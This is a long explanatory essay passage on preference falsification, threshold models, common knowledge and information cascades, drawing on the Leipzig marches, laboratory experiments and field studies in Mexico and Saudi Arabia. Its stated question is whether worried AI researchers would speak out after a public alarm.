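Granovetter took thresholds as given. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explained how they could arise among people who dislike their government. A person's private preference is the position she would take in a secret ballot, and her public preference is the one she expresses. If social pressure makes the two differ, she engages in preference falsification.

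Kuran puts both preferences on a scale from 0, full support for the government, to 1, full support for the opposition. Someone with private preference *x* who publicly expresses *y* gets a total benefit of

*R*(*y*) + *N*(*y* | *x*)

Here *R* is the benefit to her reputation, which grows with the number of people on the side she supports, and *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which shrinks as falsification widens the gap between *x* and *y*. The model leaves out any hope of changing the government, because one person's stance has almost no effect on whether it changes.

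In a simple version, she gains an amount equal to the share of people on her side and loses an amount equal to the gap between her public position and her private preference, *x*, which runs from 0 (government) to 1 (opposition). Suppose she expects a share *S* of people to support the opposition. Joining them gives her *S* − (1 − *x*), and siding with the government gives her (1 − *S*) − *x*. She joins if *S* is above 1 − *x*, so a person whose private preference is 0.8 has a threshold of 20%.

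If everyone's private preference is 0.7, a secret ballot would bring the government down. But each person will oppose it openly only if she expects at least 30% of the others to do so. If everyone expects no open opposition, there is none, and the expectation proves correct. If some event then leads everyone to expect 35%, everyone opposes the government openly, even though no private opinion has changed.

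In Kuran's model, discontent can also grow for years without showing, because a change in private opinion can't start a revolution by itself. If private preferences rose from 0.7 to 0.9, everyone would stay silent as before, although an expectation of only 10% would now be enough to make them speak out.

This is why he thinks revolutions surprise even the people who make them. Each person knows what she thinks, and perhaps what a few friends think, but has no easy way to find out about everyone else. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study concluded that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against him, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country to take him when his French visa ran out. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience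 that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks.

The events that set these revolutions off were often minor, and some were welcome. Kuran thinks the French and Iranian governments helped start the revolutions against them by easing repression. In Petrograd, a food queue, a factory lockout and a Women's Day march happened to fill the streets on the same day, and the inexperienced units that had replaced the usual garrison disintegrated when they met the crowd.

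People also falsify their preferences after a revolution, by exaggerating how early they turned against the old order. This makes the revolution seem inevitable in hindsight. If AI researchers ever come to agree that the danger is serious, their recollections of when they began to worry will be suspect for the same reason.

In an interview with the online magazine Persuasion, Kuran extended the explanation to Brexit and Donald Trump's election, which also surprised many people. It fits these cases less well, because voters could express their private preferences in a secret ballot without waiting for anyone else, and forecasters can misjudge a close vote even if nobody hides their preferences.

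### The Monday marches in Leipzig

In 1991, Kuran applied his theory to the Eastern European revolutions. The best-documented example is Leipzig, in East Germany. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997) that the government violently put down a revolt by 500,000 people in 1953, and that the country saw no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years.

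A small congregation had met at Leipzig's St Nicholas Church every Monday since the early 1980s to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989 about 1,200 people gathered there, according to the Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party), and agents of the Stasi, the secret police, tore down their banners. Three weeks later police blocked the road to the market, so the crowd marched along the ring road. The Museum in der Runden Ecke's *September 25, 1989* puts that march at about 5,000 people and describes the police as too surprised to intervene. Its account of the following week, *October 2, 1989*, links that week's larger crowd to the tens of thousands of East Germans who had left for the West that summer.

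| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout | What onlookers could infer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 | Some people will protest openly, and the Stasi will use force |
| 25 September | 5,000 | The police may let a march go ahead |
| 2 October | 20,000 | Far more people want change than the usual dissidents |
| 9 October | 80,000 | The state will hold back even from a huge crowd |
| 16 October | 120,000 | Marching is now fairly safe |
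| 23 October | Over 240,000 | Opposition is normal in Leipzig |
| 6 November | Over 300,000 | The government has lost the city |

The party removed the country's leader, Erich Honecker, eight days after the 9 October march, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days after the 6 November march. The German broadcaster DW reports that coverage on West German television encouraged more people to join in. The time and place also helped, because everyone knew where a crowd would be on Monday evening and nobody had to organise one. The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp and his colleagues regard the setting as a perfect example of a Schelling focal point.

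Safety in numbers explains much of this growth, since the police can't arrest 80,000 people. But Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, puts more weight on what people learned from the demonstrations. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations, in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and argued that they revealed some of what the regime had hidden about how bad it was. Each East German knew how the state had treated her and her family, but not how many others had similar experiences. Lohmann borrowed the term "informational cascade" from Bikhchandani and colleagues, who used it for a process that hides what people know rather than revealing it.

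On this view, a march is informative to the extent that its size differs from what people expected. Who takes part also matters, because onlookers learn little from committed dissidents, who would have marched anyway, and much more from apparently moderate people with something to lose.

Lohmann's account has two advantages over one based on safety in numbers. Information can sway people who never march, such as officials and soldiers, which helps explain why a well-armed government gave way. Lohmann also argues that the demonstrations later dwindled, even though marching had become safer than ever, because they had little left to reveal. But many people may have stopped marching because they had got what they wanted.

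Safety in numbers is close to the permission account, because the crowd makes it safer to act on what one already thinks. Lohmann's explanation, in which people change their minds about the regime, is closer to the evidence account. So even the standard historical example of hidden dissent surfacing doesn't show that permission alone can bring it out.

Surveys haven't settled what the marchers were thinking. Opp and his colleagues questioned 1,300 Leipzig residents in late 1990, and many said they had believed their own participation made a difference. Opp concluded that people had overestimated their influence and that this helped explain why they marched. Lohmann objected that respondents already knew the protests had succeeded, which could easily have affected their memories.

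She also showed that people could have marched without any such illusion. In her model, the regime falls if at least three of ten people march, and its fall is worth 1 to each of the ten. Each person has a private cost of marching, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and marches if that cost is lower than her chance of deciding whether the revolt succeeds. The model has three equilibria, in which people march if their cost is below 0, 0.036 or 0.282. The revolt never succeeds in the first, succeeds about 0.5% of the time in the second and about 57% in the third. The people are the same in all three, and they all judge their influence correctly. In his reply, Opp argued that we can learn far more about the protesters' attitudes from survey data than from an unrealistic model with no empirical input. That is fair, since the model shows only that people didn't need to be mistaken about their influence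 to march.

### Whether the theory explains too much

Anyone can explain a sudden shift afterwards by choosing thresholds that would have produced it, or explain the lack of one by assuming a gap in the chain of thresholds. Kuran also chose revolutions that nobody had foreseen, and compared this choice to medical research on why seemingly healthy people die of heart attacks. Such cases can show how hidden opposition surfaces, but not how many quiet societies have hidden opposition.

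To do better, researchers would have to measure thresholds before people act. Granovetter admitted that this is difficult. He suggested starting with a group that has already acted and counting how many people acted before each member did. If thresholds depend on traits such as age or education, a researcher can use those traits to predict what another group will do, though the counts explain nothing about the first group.

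David Dozier tried this in 1977 with records of the month when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. He estimated how thresholds depended on women's characteristics in 18 villages and used the results to predict adoption in the other five. When those characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, the method did worse than ordinary statistical prediction. When they explained more than half, it did much better, and many of its predictions were almost exactly right. But as Granovetter noted, Dozier couldn't have measured some of the characteristics before the period he was predicting, so this was not a true forecast.

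The order in which people act can also mislead, because people who seem to be imitating each other may be responding separately to the same event, which is called spurious herding. Granovetter quotes Max Weber's example of people in the street who all put up their umbrellas when it starts to rain. The tenth person is probably reacting to the rain rather than to the other nine.

Some people, like Chwe's beachgoer, may even be less inclined to act when others do. Granovetter's simple model does not account for people who stay at home because enough others are going. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager points out that theories of protest make conflicting predictions about how people respond to others' participation. His team studied rallies by the AfD, a far-right German party, and the demonstrations against them. According to a summary by the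 University of Cologne, supporters of the two camps responded differently to news about turnout on their own side.

Laboratory experimenters such as Damon Centola can avoid some of these problems by deciding how many people will push for a change. Outside the laboratory, a researcher could ask AI scientists in confidence how many of their colleagues would have to speak out before they would do so too, then publish a prediction that a later event could prove wrong. However, people may not know their own thresholds, and a threshold for signing a letter may differ from one for resigning.

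### Pledges that depend on other people

The open letter whose names stay secret until five hundred people have signed is a conditional pledge, which commits people only if enough others join. In Granovetter's altered crowd, only one person acts, because nobody has a threshold of 1. But if all 100 acted together, everyone's threshold would be met. A conditional pledge lets them do that without needing someone with a threshold of 1.

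A pledge can fail because its target is too low or too high. In the bell-curve crowd, only four people would act without a pledge. Suppose that people sign one whenever its target would give them enough company. A target of 10 gets nine signatures and fails. A target of 50 gets about 98, because many people who wouldn't march with nine others would march with 49. A target of 100 would also give everyone enough company, but the pledge would fail if even one person never heard of it.

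*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would kill everyone. It came with a pledge to march if enough other people also pledged. The pledge makes sense for people who agree with the book but would feel foolish or powerless in a small crowd. It won't attract people who are worried but think that marches achieve nothing.

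For that reason, the number of signatures on such a pledge is a poor measure of how many people are worried. Many sympathisers may never have heard of it, and some signers might not turn up on the day, because signing carries little risk while the target is far off. A public count that stalls can also discourage people, as a failed protest can. Organisers could hide the count until it reached the target, but they would then lose the encouragement of a rising number.

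A pledge could also ask each person how many others would have to sign before she would. An ordinary open letter, like the one that employees of AI companies signed in 2026, doesn't reveal who else would have signed if more people had. If people answered honestly, their answers would come close to measuring their thresholds in advance.

### Why the size of an alarm is a poor guide to its effect

Suppose that 0 on the scale now means dismissing the danger of AI and 1 means demanding strong action on it. The table applies the simple version of Kuran's model to three invented groups. In each group, everyone dismisses the danger in public until an alarm changes how many people they expect to speak out.

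| Private preferences | Everyone expects 35% to speak out | Everyone expects 75% to speak out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.7 | All speak out | All speak out |
| 30% at 0.9 and 70% at 0.2 | 30% speak out | 30% speak out |
| Everyone at 0.3 | Nobody speaks out | All speak out |

An observer couldn't tell these groups apart beforehand. A modest alarm transforms the group where everyone is at 0.7, but an alarm that raises expectations more than twice as much moves only a minority of the divided group. So if earlier events, such as the release of ChatGPT, failed to make people speak out, a smaller event might succeed later, once private opinion had shifted, but a much larger one might also fail.

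In the group where everyone is at 0.3, the larger alarm gets people to demand action that most of them privately think is unnecessary, so it creates preference falsification instead of ending it. Kuran thinks revolutionary governments often turn on their own supporters because they suspect this kind of insincerity and remember how quickly the last government's support collapsed. AI policies that rested on insincere agreement could lose support just as quickly.

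## Laboratory experiments on common knowledge, herding and tipping

The three invented groups differed only in private preferences that no outsider could see. Experimenters can partly avoid this problem by paying participants, so that everyone has a known reason to act, and then varying what participants know about one another.

### Butchers, bakers and a loudspeaker

The closest test of the permission account is a game in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014), which paired people online as a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit. They could earn more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made buns, but anyone who tried this without the other earned less than by working alone. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports that 1,033 people took part across four experiments.

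The people choosing knew that conditions were good enough for working together to pay, but they varied in how much they knew about their partner's knowledge. The table describes this from the baker's point of view.

| Knowledge | How news of the price spread | Share who tried to work together |
|---|---|---|
| Private | A messenger told the baker but not the butcher | 10–15% |
| Shared | The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew | About half |
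| Shared, one layer deeper | The butcher knew that the baker knew, but not that the baker knew that he knew | About half |
| Common | A loudspeaker told everyone | 85–90% |

The ranges come from two sets of rounded figures. Kyle Thomas gave 15%, 50% and 85% in the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, a report of a talk by Pinker, gives about 10%, just under half and about 90%.

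As expected, few people tried to work together under private knowledge, since a butcher who hasn't heard the price has little reason to make hot dogs. The difference between about half and nearly everyone is more interesting, because the butcher had heard the same news in both cases. Those two cases roughly match the email to Ana and the lecturer's announcement, and publicity made a large difference.

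The gap may overstate the value of full common knowledge, though. The messenger spelled out what the butcher didn't know, which could have raised doubts that an ordinary private message would not. None of the four conditions resembled an email that lists its recipients, which might have worked nearly as well as the loudspeaker.

The players in the market game also didn't risk looking foolish. A baker left with unsold buns lost money, so the game tests Maya's reason for caring about common knowledge better than it tests embarrassment. To study embarrassment, Thomas, DeScioli and Pinker had people sing Adele's "Rolling in the Deep" over a video link to judges who were actually a recording. Some singers thought the judges didn't know the singers could see them, while others thought the link openly worked both ways. According to the Association for Psychological Science, both groups were embarrassed,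 but the second group much more so. Publicity therefore seems to make embarrassment worse, whereas Yudkowsky's alarm would only work if publicity removed it.

### What people infer from a public event

A loudspeaker announcement could also lead people to act together without anyone thinking about what others think. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, concede that the earlier experiments can't rule this out. Corals time the release of their eggs and sperm by the full moon without any reasoning about other corals, and people might likewise have a direct urge to act together after a public event.

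The researchers therefore asked people what they inferred. In one of their two studies, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards, Edward and Sally, who see a student spill coffee in a library. In one version the guards can see each other, and in another each is hidden behind bookshelves. Participants read a sentence about what Sally knows that Edward knows that Sally knows, and so on through 18 layers. Nobody could follow it, so the researchers asked whether Edward would be justified in believing it. When the guards could see each other, 89.5% said yes, compared with 17.5% when they were hidden.

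This is decent evidence that people draw the right inference from publicity, though the participants were judging cartoon characters and had nothing at stake. They also sometimes inferred too much shared knowledge. Even when neither guard could see the other, participants were on average 30–36% confident that Edward believed Sally knew he had seen the spill. Two of the three researchers had made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it.

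Other experiments suggest that people can often coordinate with less than common knowledge. In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2012) had pairs play a game in which both did best if both picked the highest number, and showed them on-screen advice to pick it. The advice helped even when players had no assurance that their partners could see it, and making it common knowledge did not reliably work better than giving players a couple of layers of knowledge about what their partners knew. In another investment game, Bosworth found that people were more willing to invest when they believed that others expected them to. But learning that others expected them not to invest had no effect compared with not knowing what others expected.

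### Meeting in the canteen

In Rubinstein's model, players stay silent even after a hundred confirmations. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) tests how people behave in a simpler game with the same structure.

Two colleagues arrive at work by bus, ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10. Each knows only her own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office, and it is bad for them if one goes to the canteen while the other goes to the office.

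Someone who arrives at 8:50 can't safely go to the canteen, because her colleague may arrive at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 can't safely go either, because her colleague may arrive at 8:50 and avoid the canteen for that reason. The same argument rules out the canteen at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. The only strategy that never leaves the two in different places is for both to go to the office every day.

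The main experiment had 680 online participants, and another 122 students played a version without real money. Each online player started with a $10 bonus and lost some of it each round, up to $9.21 for one failure to match. If both players had always gone to the office with full confidence, each would have kept $9.80. Players kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left.

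About 90% of people who arrived at 8:40 went to the canteen, as did about half of those who arrived at 8:50. Experiencing bad outcomes hardly changed this. Afterwards, fewer than 4% correctly answered that no arrival time would have been safe, even if they had agreed on one beforehand. When asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, although many may have understood "common knowledge" in its everyday sense.

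Still, going to the canteen at 8:40 was a reasonable choice for one person. Her colleague was equally likely to have arrived at 8:30, when nearly everyone went to the canteen, or at 8:50, when about half did. So she had about a three in four chance of matching her colleague by going to the canteen, and a one in four chance by going to the office. Even someone who had followed the whole argument would have done better going to the canteen, unless she could persuade her colleague to follow it too.

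In the canteen game, then, people acted too readily on limited knowledge, while in the market experiment about half held back. Perhaps that is because the messenger in the market told people what their partner didn't know, whereas canteen players had to work it out. Bolander and colleagues also note that people's willingness to coordinate in the market experiment didn't vary with the payoffs as expected. That is hard to reconcile with the theory, under which Maya should demand far more confidence when she stands to lose more.

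Members of a group can therefore overestimate what they share, as well as underestimate it when everyone stays silent. After a widely reported AI incident, an employee might assume that everyone at her company understood the danger and expected people to object. If only her own team had drawn that conclusion, she would be objecting alone.

### When one volunteer is enough

People in the market and the canteen wanted to do what their partners did, but in an emergency each bystander may prefer that somebody else act. *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (Thomas, De Freitas and colleagues, 2016) tested how knowledge affects people in that position.

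*The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* (Jarrett, 2016) describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 people played merchants who earned $1 a day in groups of two or five. Sometimes the market manager needed one of them to help. The helper gave up 50 cents, but if nobody helped, the manager fined everyone $1.

When a loudspeaker announced the problem, participants in groups of five were less likely to help than those in pairs. A participant was more likely to help if she knew that the other merchants hadn't heard about the problem. She was less likely to help if she knew that they had heard but didn't know that she had, presumably because she expected them to feel responsible for helping. With further layers of knowledge about what others knew, willingness to help alternately rose and fell.

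Game theory can explain the loudspeaker result. Helping costs half as much as the fine, so a selfish merchant is indifferent between helping and waiting when there is a 50% chance that nobody else helps. If all merchants are selfish and equally likely to help, each helps 50% of the time in a pair but only about 16% of the time in a group of five, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5. The chance that nobody helps rises from 25% to 42%. Real groups may do better, since some people help regardless of what they expect the others to do.

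Some responses to AI are like this. If a regulator needs only one employee to report a dangerous fault, each employee may wait for a colleague to take the risk. Making the fault common knowledge among the employees would then make a report less likely, or at least help less than privately telling a few of them that nobody else knows.

Common knowledge with the person in need can instead make people more likely to help. Siposova, Grueneisen and colleagues gave six-year-olds a choice between collecting stickers and helping an experimenter. The children were more likely to help if they had heard about the problem together with the experimenter than if child and experimenter had heard about it separately. They had no other helper to leave the job to, and they may have felt that the experimenter was counting on them. An alarm might similarly put more pressure on an official whom everybody expects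 to respond, while reducing the pressure on everyone else.

### Public and private information in larger groups

Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, studied a game much like the staff protest, played in groups of 15. Each person chose between a safe payment and a risky one that paid only if enough others chose it too. How many others were needed depended on a number that changed from one decision to the next. In some sessions everyone saw this number exactly, while in others each person saw her own slightly inaccurate version.

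As in the protest, there can be more than one equilibrium only if everyone sees the exact number, so in theory the two conditions are very different. Heinemann and his colleagues observed only small differences. People in both conditions took the risk on one side of a cutoff and played safe on the other. Public information moved the cutoff somewhat in the direction that was better for the group, but it didn't make groups switch unpredictably between taking the risk and playing safe.

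This effect is much weaker than the one in the butcher and baker game. One likely reason is that people with private information here knew that everyone else had nearly the same information, so they didn't have to worry that the others were uninformed.

In *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (2014), Camille Cornand and Heinemann tested whether people rely on public signals as heavily as Morris and Shin predicted. They paid participants both for accuracy and for matching a partner. Participants gave the public signal more weight than an equally precise private one, but less than the equilibrium weight. Their choices were close to those of someone who thinks only a step or two ahead about what others will do.

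The difference matters in the earlier interview example, where the public report put the danger at 2, the researcher's own evidence put it at 8, and in equilibrium she said 3. Suppose instead that she assumes her colleagues will state their honest estimates, and chooses her best response to that. Her weight on the report falls from 0.83 to 0.53, and she says 4.8. If everyone does this, the average squared error is about 0.79, compared with 1.42 in equilibrium and 1 with no report. The report therefore makes researchers more accurate when they reason in this limited way, although it makes them less accurate when they reason perfectly. Cornand and Heinemann likewise concluded that the harm Morris and Shin warned of should not arise when reasoning is this limited.

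An alarm that is only weak evidence would also get less help from publicity than the equilibrium formula suggests.

### Cascades that form and break

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt used two urns to test the theory behind Nadia, Owen and Priya. Two thirds of the balls in one urn were of one kind, and two thirds of the balls in the other urn were of the other kind. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. Each student earned money for being right.

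In the simplest version of the experiment, cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early announcements made one possible. In some, students settled on the wrong urn because the first few happened to draw misleading balls. Two draws are both misleading with probability 1/9 and both accurate with probability 4/9, so one cascade in five should be wrong if everyone reasons correctly and relies on her own ball whenever the evidence is balanced.

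Later work found that people are less willing to follow others than this suggests. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Georg Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 such experiments. On average, people went against their own information only when it was at least twice as likely to be wrong as right. A rational person would do so as soon as it was more likely to be wrong than right. Priya privately judged the danger to be real, but after hearing her colleagues she thought there was a 57% chance she was wrong. That is well short of two to one, so the average participant in her place would still have said that the danger was real.

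This kind of stubbornness costs a person money but helps those who choose after her, because her choice reveals what she saw. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (2007), Jacob Goeree and his colleagues ran much longer sequences than Anderson and Holt had. Cascades kept collapsing and re-forming, and they switched from the wrong answer to the right one more often than the reverse.

These results make a pure cascade a less convincing explanation for decades of calm among AI researchers. If people generally overrate their own evidence, somebody should have publicly disagreed fairly soon, and others should have learned from it. But participants in the laboratory knew that everyone's ball was equally informative, whereas a doctoral student who disagrees with a famous professor may reasonably think that the professor has seen more evidence. Participants also learned at the end of the session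 which urn had been used, and the student gets no such prompt answer.

### A committed minority

In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018), Damon Centola, Joshua Becker and colleagues tested whether a few determined people can overturn an established habit. They recruited 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, pairs saw a picture of a face and tried to give it the same name, earning money if they matched and losing money if they didn't. Each group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added people who always used a different name, whatever anyone else did.

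When these people made up less than about 25% of the group, the old name survived. At about 25% or more, most of the group switched. In one comparison, a single extra person made the difference, much as in Granovetter's square.

The 25% figure matched the prediction of the researchers' model, but it isn't a fixed threshold for every group. In the model, it depends on how much of their past experience people take into account. Centola's participants were also choosing a name for a stranger's face, and presumably didn't care which name won. AI researchers, however, disagree about whether the danger exists, and if a quarter of them repeated a warning, the rest could become more opposed. Centola's participants also had no hidden views to reveal, so their switch shows how a convention can tip but provides little evidence about pluralistic ignorance.

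In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed the payoffs so that people came to prefer a new behaviour, while anyone who departed from the common choice paid a penalty. Many groups kept to the old behaviour long after it had become bad for them. Most abandoned it when the experimenters helped members reach a common understanding that change would benefit them. This is some of the better laboratory evidence for the permission account, although the penalties were sums of money that everyone understood.

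Researchers have also begun to run such experiments on language models. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, Yashwanth YS (2026) had 20 agents discuss a policy after instructing 16 of them to oppose it privately and four to support it. Across eight models, 64–94% of the opponents avoided opposing the policy in public. After the discussion, opponents in three of the models estimated on average that 66%, 49% and 42% of the group was privately against it, when the true figure was 80%. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, but the experimenter assigned the private views, whereas with people it is an open question whether the hidden disagreement exists. The instructions also suggested that most others supported the policy and asked the agents to fit in, though many still conformed without those prompts. An agent with an assigned opinion also has no conviction to suppress or career to protect.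 The experiment may help people who use language models to simulate societies, but it can't show how many worried researchers keep quiet.

### What money and strangers leave out

The market experiment shows that publicity can change behaviour even when payoffs and first-order beliefs stay the same. The permission account requires such a mechanism. How far the result applies to AI depends on features that the experimenters had good reason to leave out.

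Nobody in the market had cause to doubt the price. A loudspeaker announcement about AI would make it common knowledge that somebody had given a warning, but not that the warning was right. Maya and Tom could hear the same alarm, know that they had both heard it, and still each suspect that the other thought it was hype. An experimenter could test this by having the loudspeaker announce a forecast from a source that only some players trusted, without revealing which players trusted it.

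Reputation is also hard to reproduce in an hour-long session. Most players were anonymous, and a player who acted alone lost money but no professional standing. A researcher who gives a false alarm may have it held against her in every later grant application. But if people respond to publicity itself and hardly to payoffs, as the market results suggest, this difference might matter less than the theory implies. Experimenters could test this by showing later partners how often each player had acted alone and been wrong.

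When a career or a catastrophe is at stake, people may reason more carefully, or they may copy others more because they are frightened. The canteen players barely changed their choices when they faced penalties that could wipe out most of their bonus in one round, but even their whole bonus was only $10.

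## Field experiments: broadcasts and corrected beliefs about others

Researchers in Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong have studied people who had more to fear than participants in laboratory experiments, such as gossiping neighbours or the police. Some studies varied how publicly people heard a message, and others privately told people what those around them thought or planned. But the best-known field evidence on publicity comes from advertisers, who have money at stake.

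### What advertisers pay for

Chwe (1998) observed in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* that makers of "social" goods tend to advertise on popular and expensive television shows. Nyhan (2005) explains that social goods are things like cars, sneakers and beer, which a person likes partly because other people like them. Chwe argues that companies pay extra for popular shows because viewers know that others are watching.

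The Super Bowl is the extreme case, and Apple used it to introduce the Macintosh. A new kind of computer is more useful if many other people buy it, so buyers want to know what others will do. Pastine and Pastine (2002) suggest that Microsoft's huge campaign for Windows 95 also coordinated buyers' expectations about which operating system would win.

The pattern has other possible explanations. One commercial on a show with 20 million viewers reaches 20 million different people, whereas ten commercials on smaller shows will reach some people several times and others never. A company with a new product might pay more for the wider reach even if viewers never thought about one another. Makers of cars and beer may also want to reach the particular people who watch popular shows.

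Advertising could coordinate buyers without common knowledge. *Advertising and Coordination in Markets with Consumption Scale Effects* models people who value a product more when more people buy it, but who can't observe how much a company advertises. In the model, someone who hasn't seen a commercial for a product suspects that it isn't worth much, and companies advertise to avoid this. In Vikander's explanation, which is based on status, companies advertise expensive goods to people unlikely to buy them so that those people will recognise the wealthy customers who do. This requires buyers to have only one layer of beliefs about what others know.

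Chwe's evidence also concerns what companies buy, which shows what they expect to work. It doesn't show why viewers respond.

### A soap opera heard alone or in public

Arias (2019), in *How Does Media Influence Social Norms?*, came closer to separating the effects of publicity and reach in San Bartolomé Quialana, a community of about 2,500 people in Oaxaca, Mexico. Working with UNESCO and a local organisation, he used a 57-minute audio soap opera about a loving husband who gradually turns violent.

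The community has a loudspeaker on top of the town hall, but steep slopes keep the sound from reaching some houses. Arias invited randomly chosen households within its reach to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall, while the others could listen from home. Outside its reach, randomly chosen households got the programme on a CD and the rest got nothing. The field workers who delivered the CDs hid any sign that they were visiting other houses and hinted that each household was getting an exclusive preview.

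A woman who got the programme on CD heard the same story and arguments as a woman who heard it in the cafeteria. If the programme worked by persuading people that the violence was wrong, it should have worked on both. But only the woman in the cafeteria knew that her neighbours had heard it and that they knew she had. If only she changed, the arguments can't have been enough on their own.

Arias surveyed 340 people over the next few days. People invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely than people with the CD to sign a petition for a support group for victims, and 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if they heard a neighbour beating his wife. They were also considerably more likely to think that the community saw the violence as a serious problem. The CD had no detectable effect compared with no programme. The loudspeaker alone changed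 people's beliefs about the violence and about their neighbours' attitudes to it, but had less effect on what they said they would do.

Only about a quarter of the invited households came to the cafeteria. Those who stayed home could still hear the loudspeaker, and the invitation had told them that others would be listening.

The script also included the claim that the citizens of Quialana believed beating women was wrong. People with the CD therefore received this claim about their neighbours in private, and it made no difference. Perhaps they needed to know that their neighbours had heard it too, or perhaps people don't treat a soap opera as a reliable source on their neighbours' opinions.

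The comparison has weaknesses. Arias assigned the invitations and CDs at random, but terrain determined which households could get which. The two areas looked alike on the characteristics he could check, and the pattern held among households within 300 metres of the town hall, but the areas might have differed in other ways. A broadcast from the town hall may also have suggested that the authorities approved of the message, in which case their apparent approval explains part of the effect. People may also have discussed the programme after the meeting.

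The survey can't show whether men became less violent either. It may only have recorded a change in what people thought they could say to an interviewer, although the permission account would also predict that change. *Silence Begets Violence* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2018) did measure violence. More than 10,000 people in 112 Ugandan villages attended a campaign with three short videos that encouraged witnesses to report violence, and violence against women fell substantially over six months. This is stronger evidence that such campaigns change behaviour, but it doesn't by itself show how much the presence of an audience contributed.

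Publicity had one unwelcome effect in Quialana. People invited to the cafeteria were more pessimistic than people given the CD about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that they may have realised how common the violence was while the programme gave them no way to act on it, or that they may have expected a backlash from some men. A public alarm about AI could leave people similarly gloomy if it didn't give them anything useful to do.

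### What Saudi husbands thought other husbands thought

In Saudi Arabia, husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. For *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of about 30 men from the same area. They asked each man whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and how many of the others in his session would say yes. 87% said yes, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low, even though each knew about half the others in his session.

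The men could have been giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers ran a national survey of about 1,500 married men and asked half of them only how many statements on a list they supported, so that no man had to reveal his view on any single statement. Estimated support for women working was 80% with this method, compared with 82% when the researchers asked directly.

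In Riyadh, half of the 500 men then saw on their phones a chart of how the men in their session had answered. Every man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Of the men who had not seen the chart, 23% chose the service, compared with 32% of those who had. The chart raised sign-ups from 21% to 34% among men who had guessed too low and hardly changed them among men who had guessed too high, but this difference in effect could be due to chance.

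The researchers phoned the men three to five months later and reached about three quarters of them.

| Three to five months later | Men who saw no chart | Men who saw the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had interviewed for one | 1% | 6% |
| Wife was working outside the home | 7% | 9% |
| Average guess of neighbours' support | 44% | 57% |

The difference in employment is too small to rule out chance. All these figures come from the husbands, some of whom may have exaggerated. But in a separate experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues observed women's behavior directly. A survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Some of the women first learned that 82% of young married men supported women working outside the home. Learning this raised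 the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up for the work from 15% to 26%.

This is probably the best field evidence for the permission account. The chart's only information about the merits of women's work was that the men's neighbours approved of it. Their approval might have persuaded some of the opponents, and the researchers didn't ask for the men's own opinions again. But the chart's effect was about as large among the men who already supported women working and so needed no persuading.

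This experiment is much weaker evidence that common knowledge matters. Each man saw the chart on his own phone, and half the room saw no chart, so the chart was closer to the teaching assistant's email than to the lecturer's announcement. It raised *q*, the chance that others approve, in the rule for leaving a room. That was enough because a man can let his wife work whether or not any other husband does the same.

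The misperception seems to come from a lack of discussion. Men who often discussed the subject with male friends and relatives made only small errors about other men's views, while those who rarely did made very large ones. But the misperception may not extend to every question about working women. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* found the same underestimate among male and female students at a Riyadh university, but markedly different patterns in answers about how women's work affects the family.

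### A march in Hong Kong

Every year on 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China, opponents of Communist Party rule used to march through the city. In 2003 about half a million people marched, and the government withdrew a national security bill. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, found that people were less willing to join the march if they expected more people to march. The theories of Granovetter and Kuran predict the opposite.

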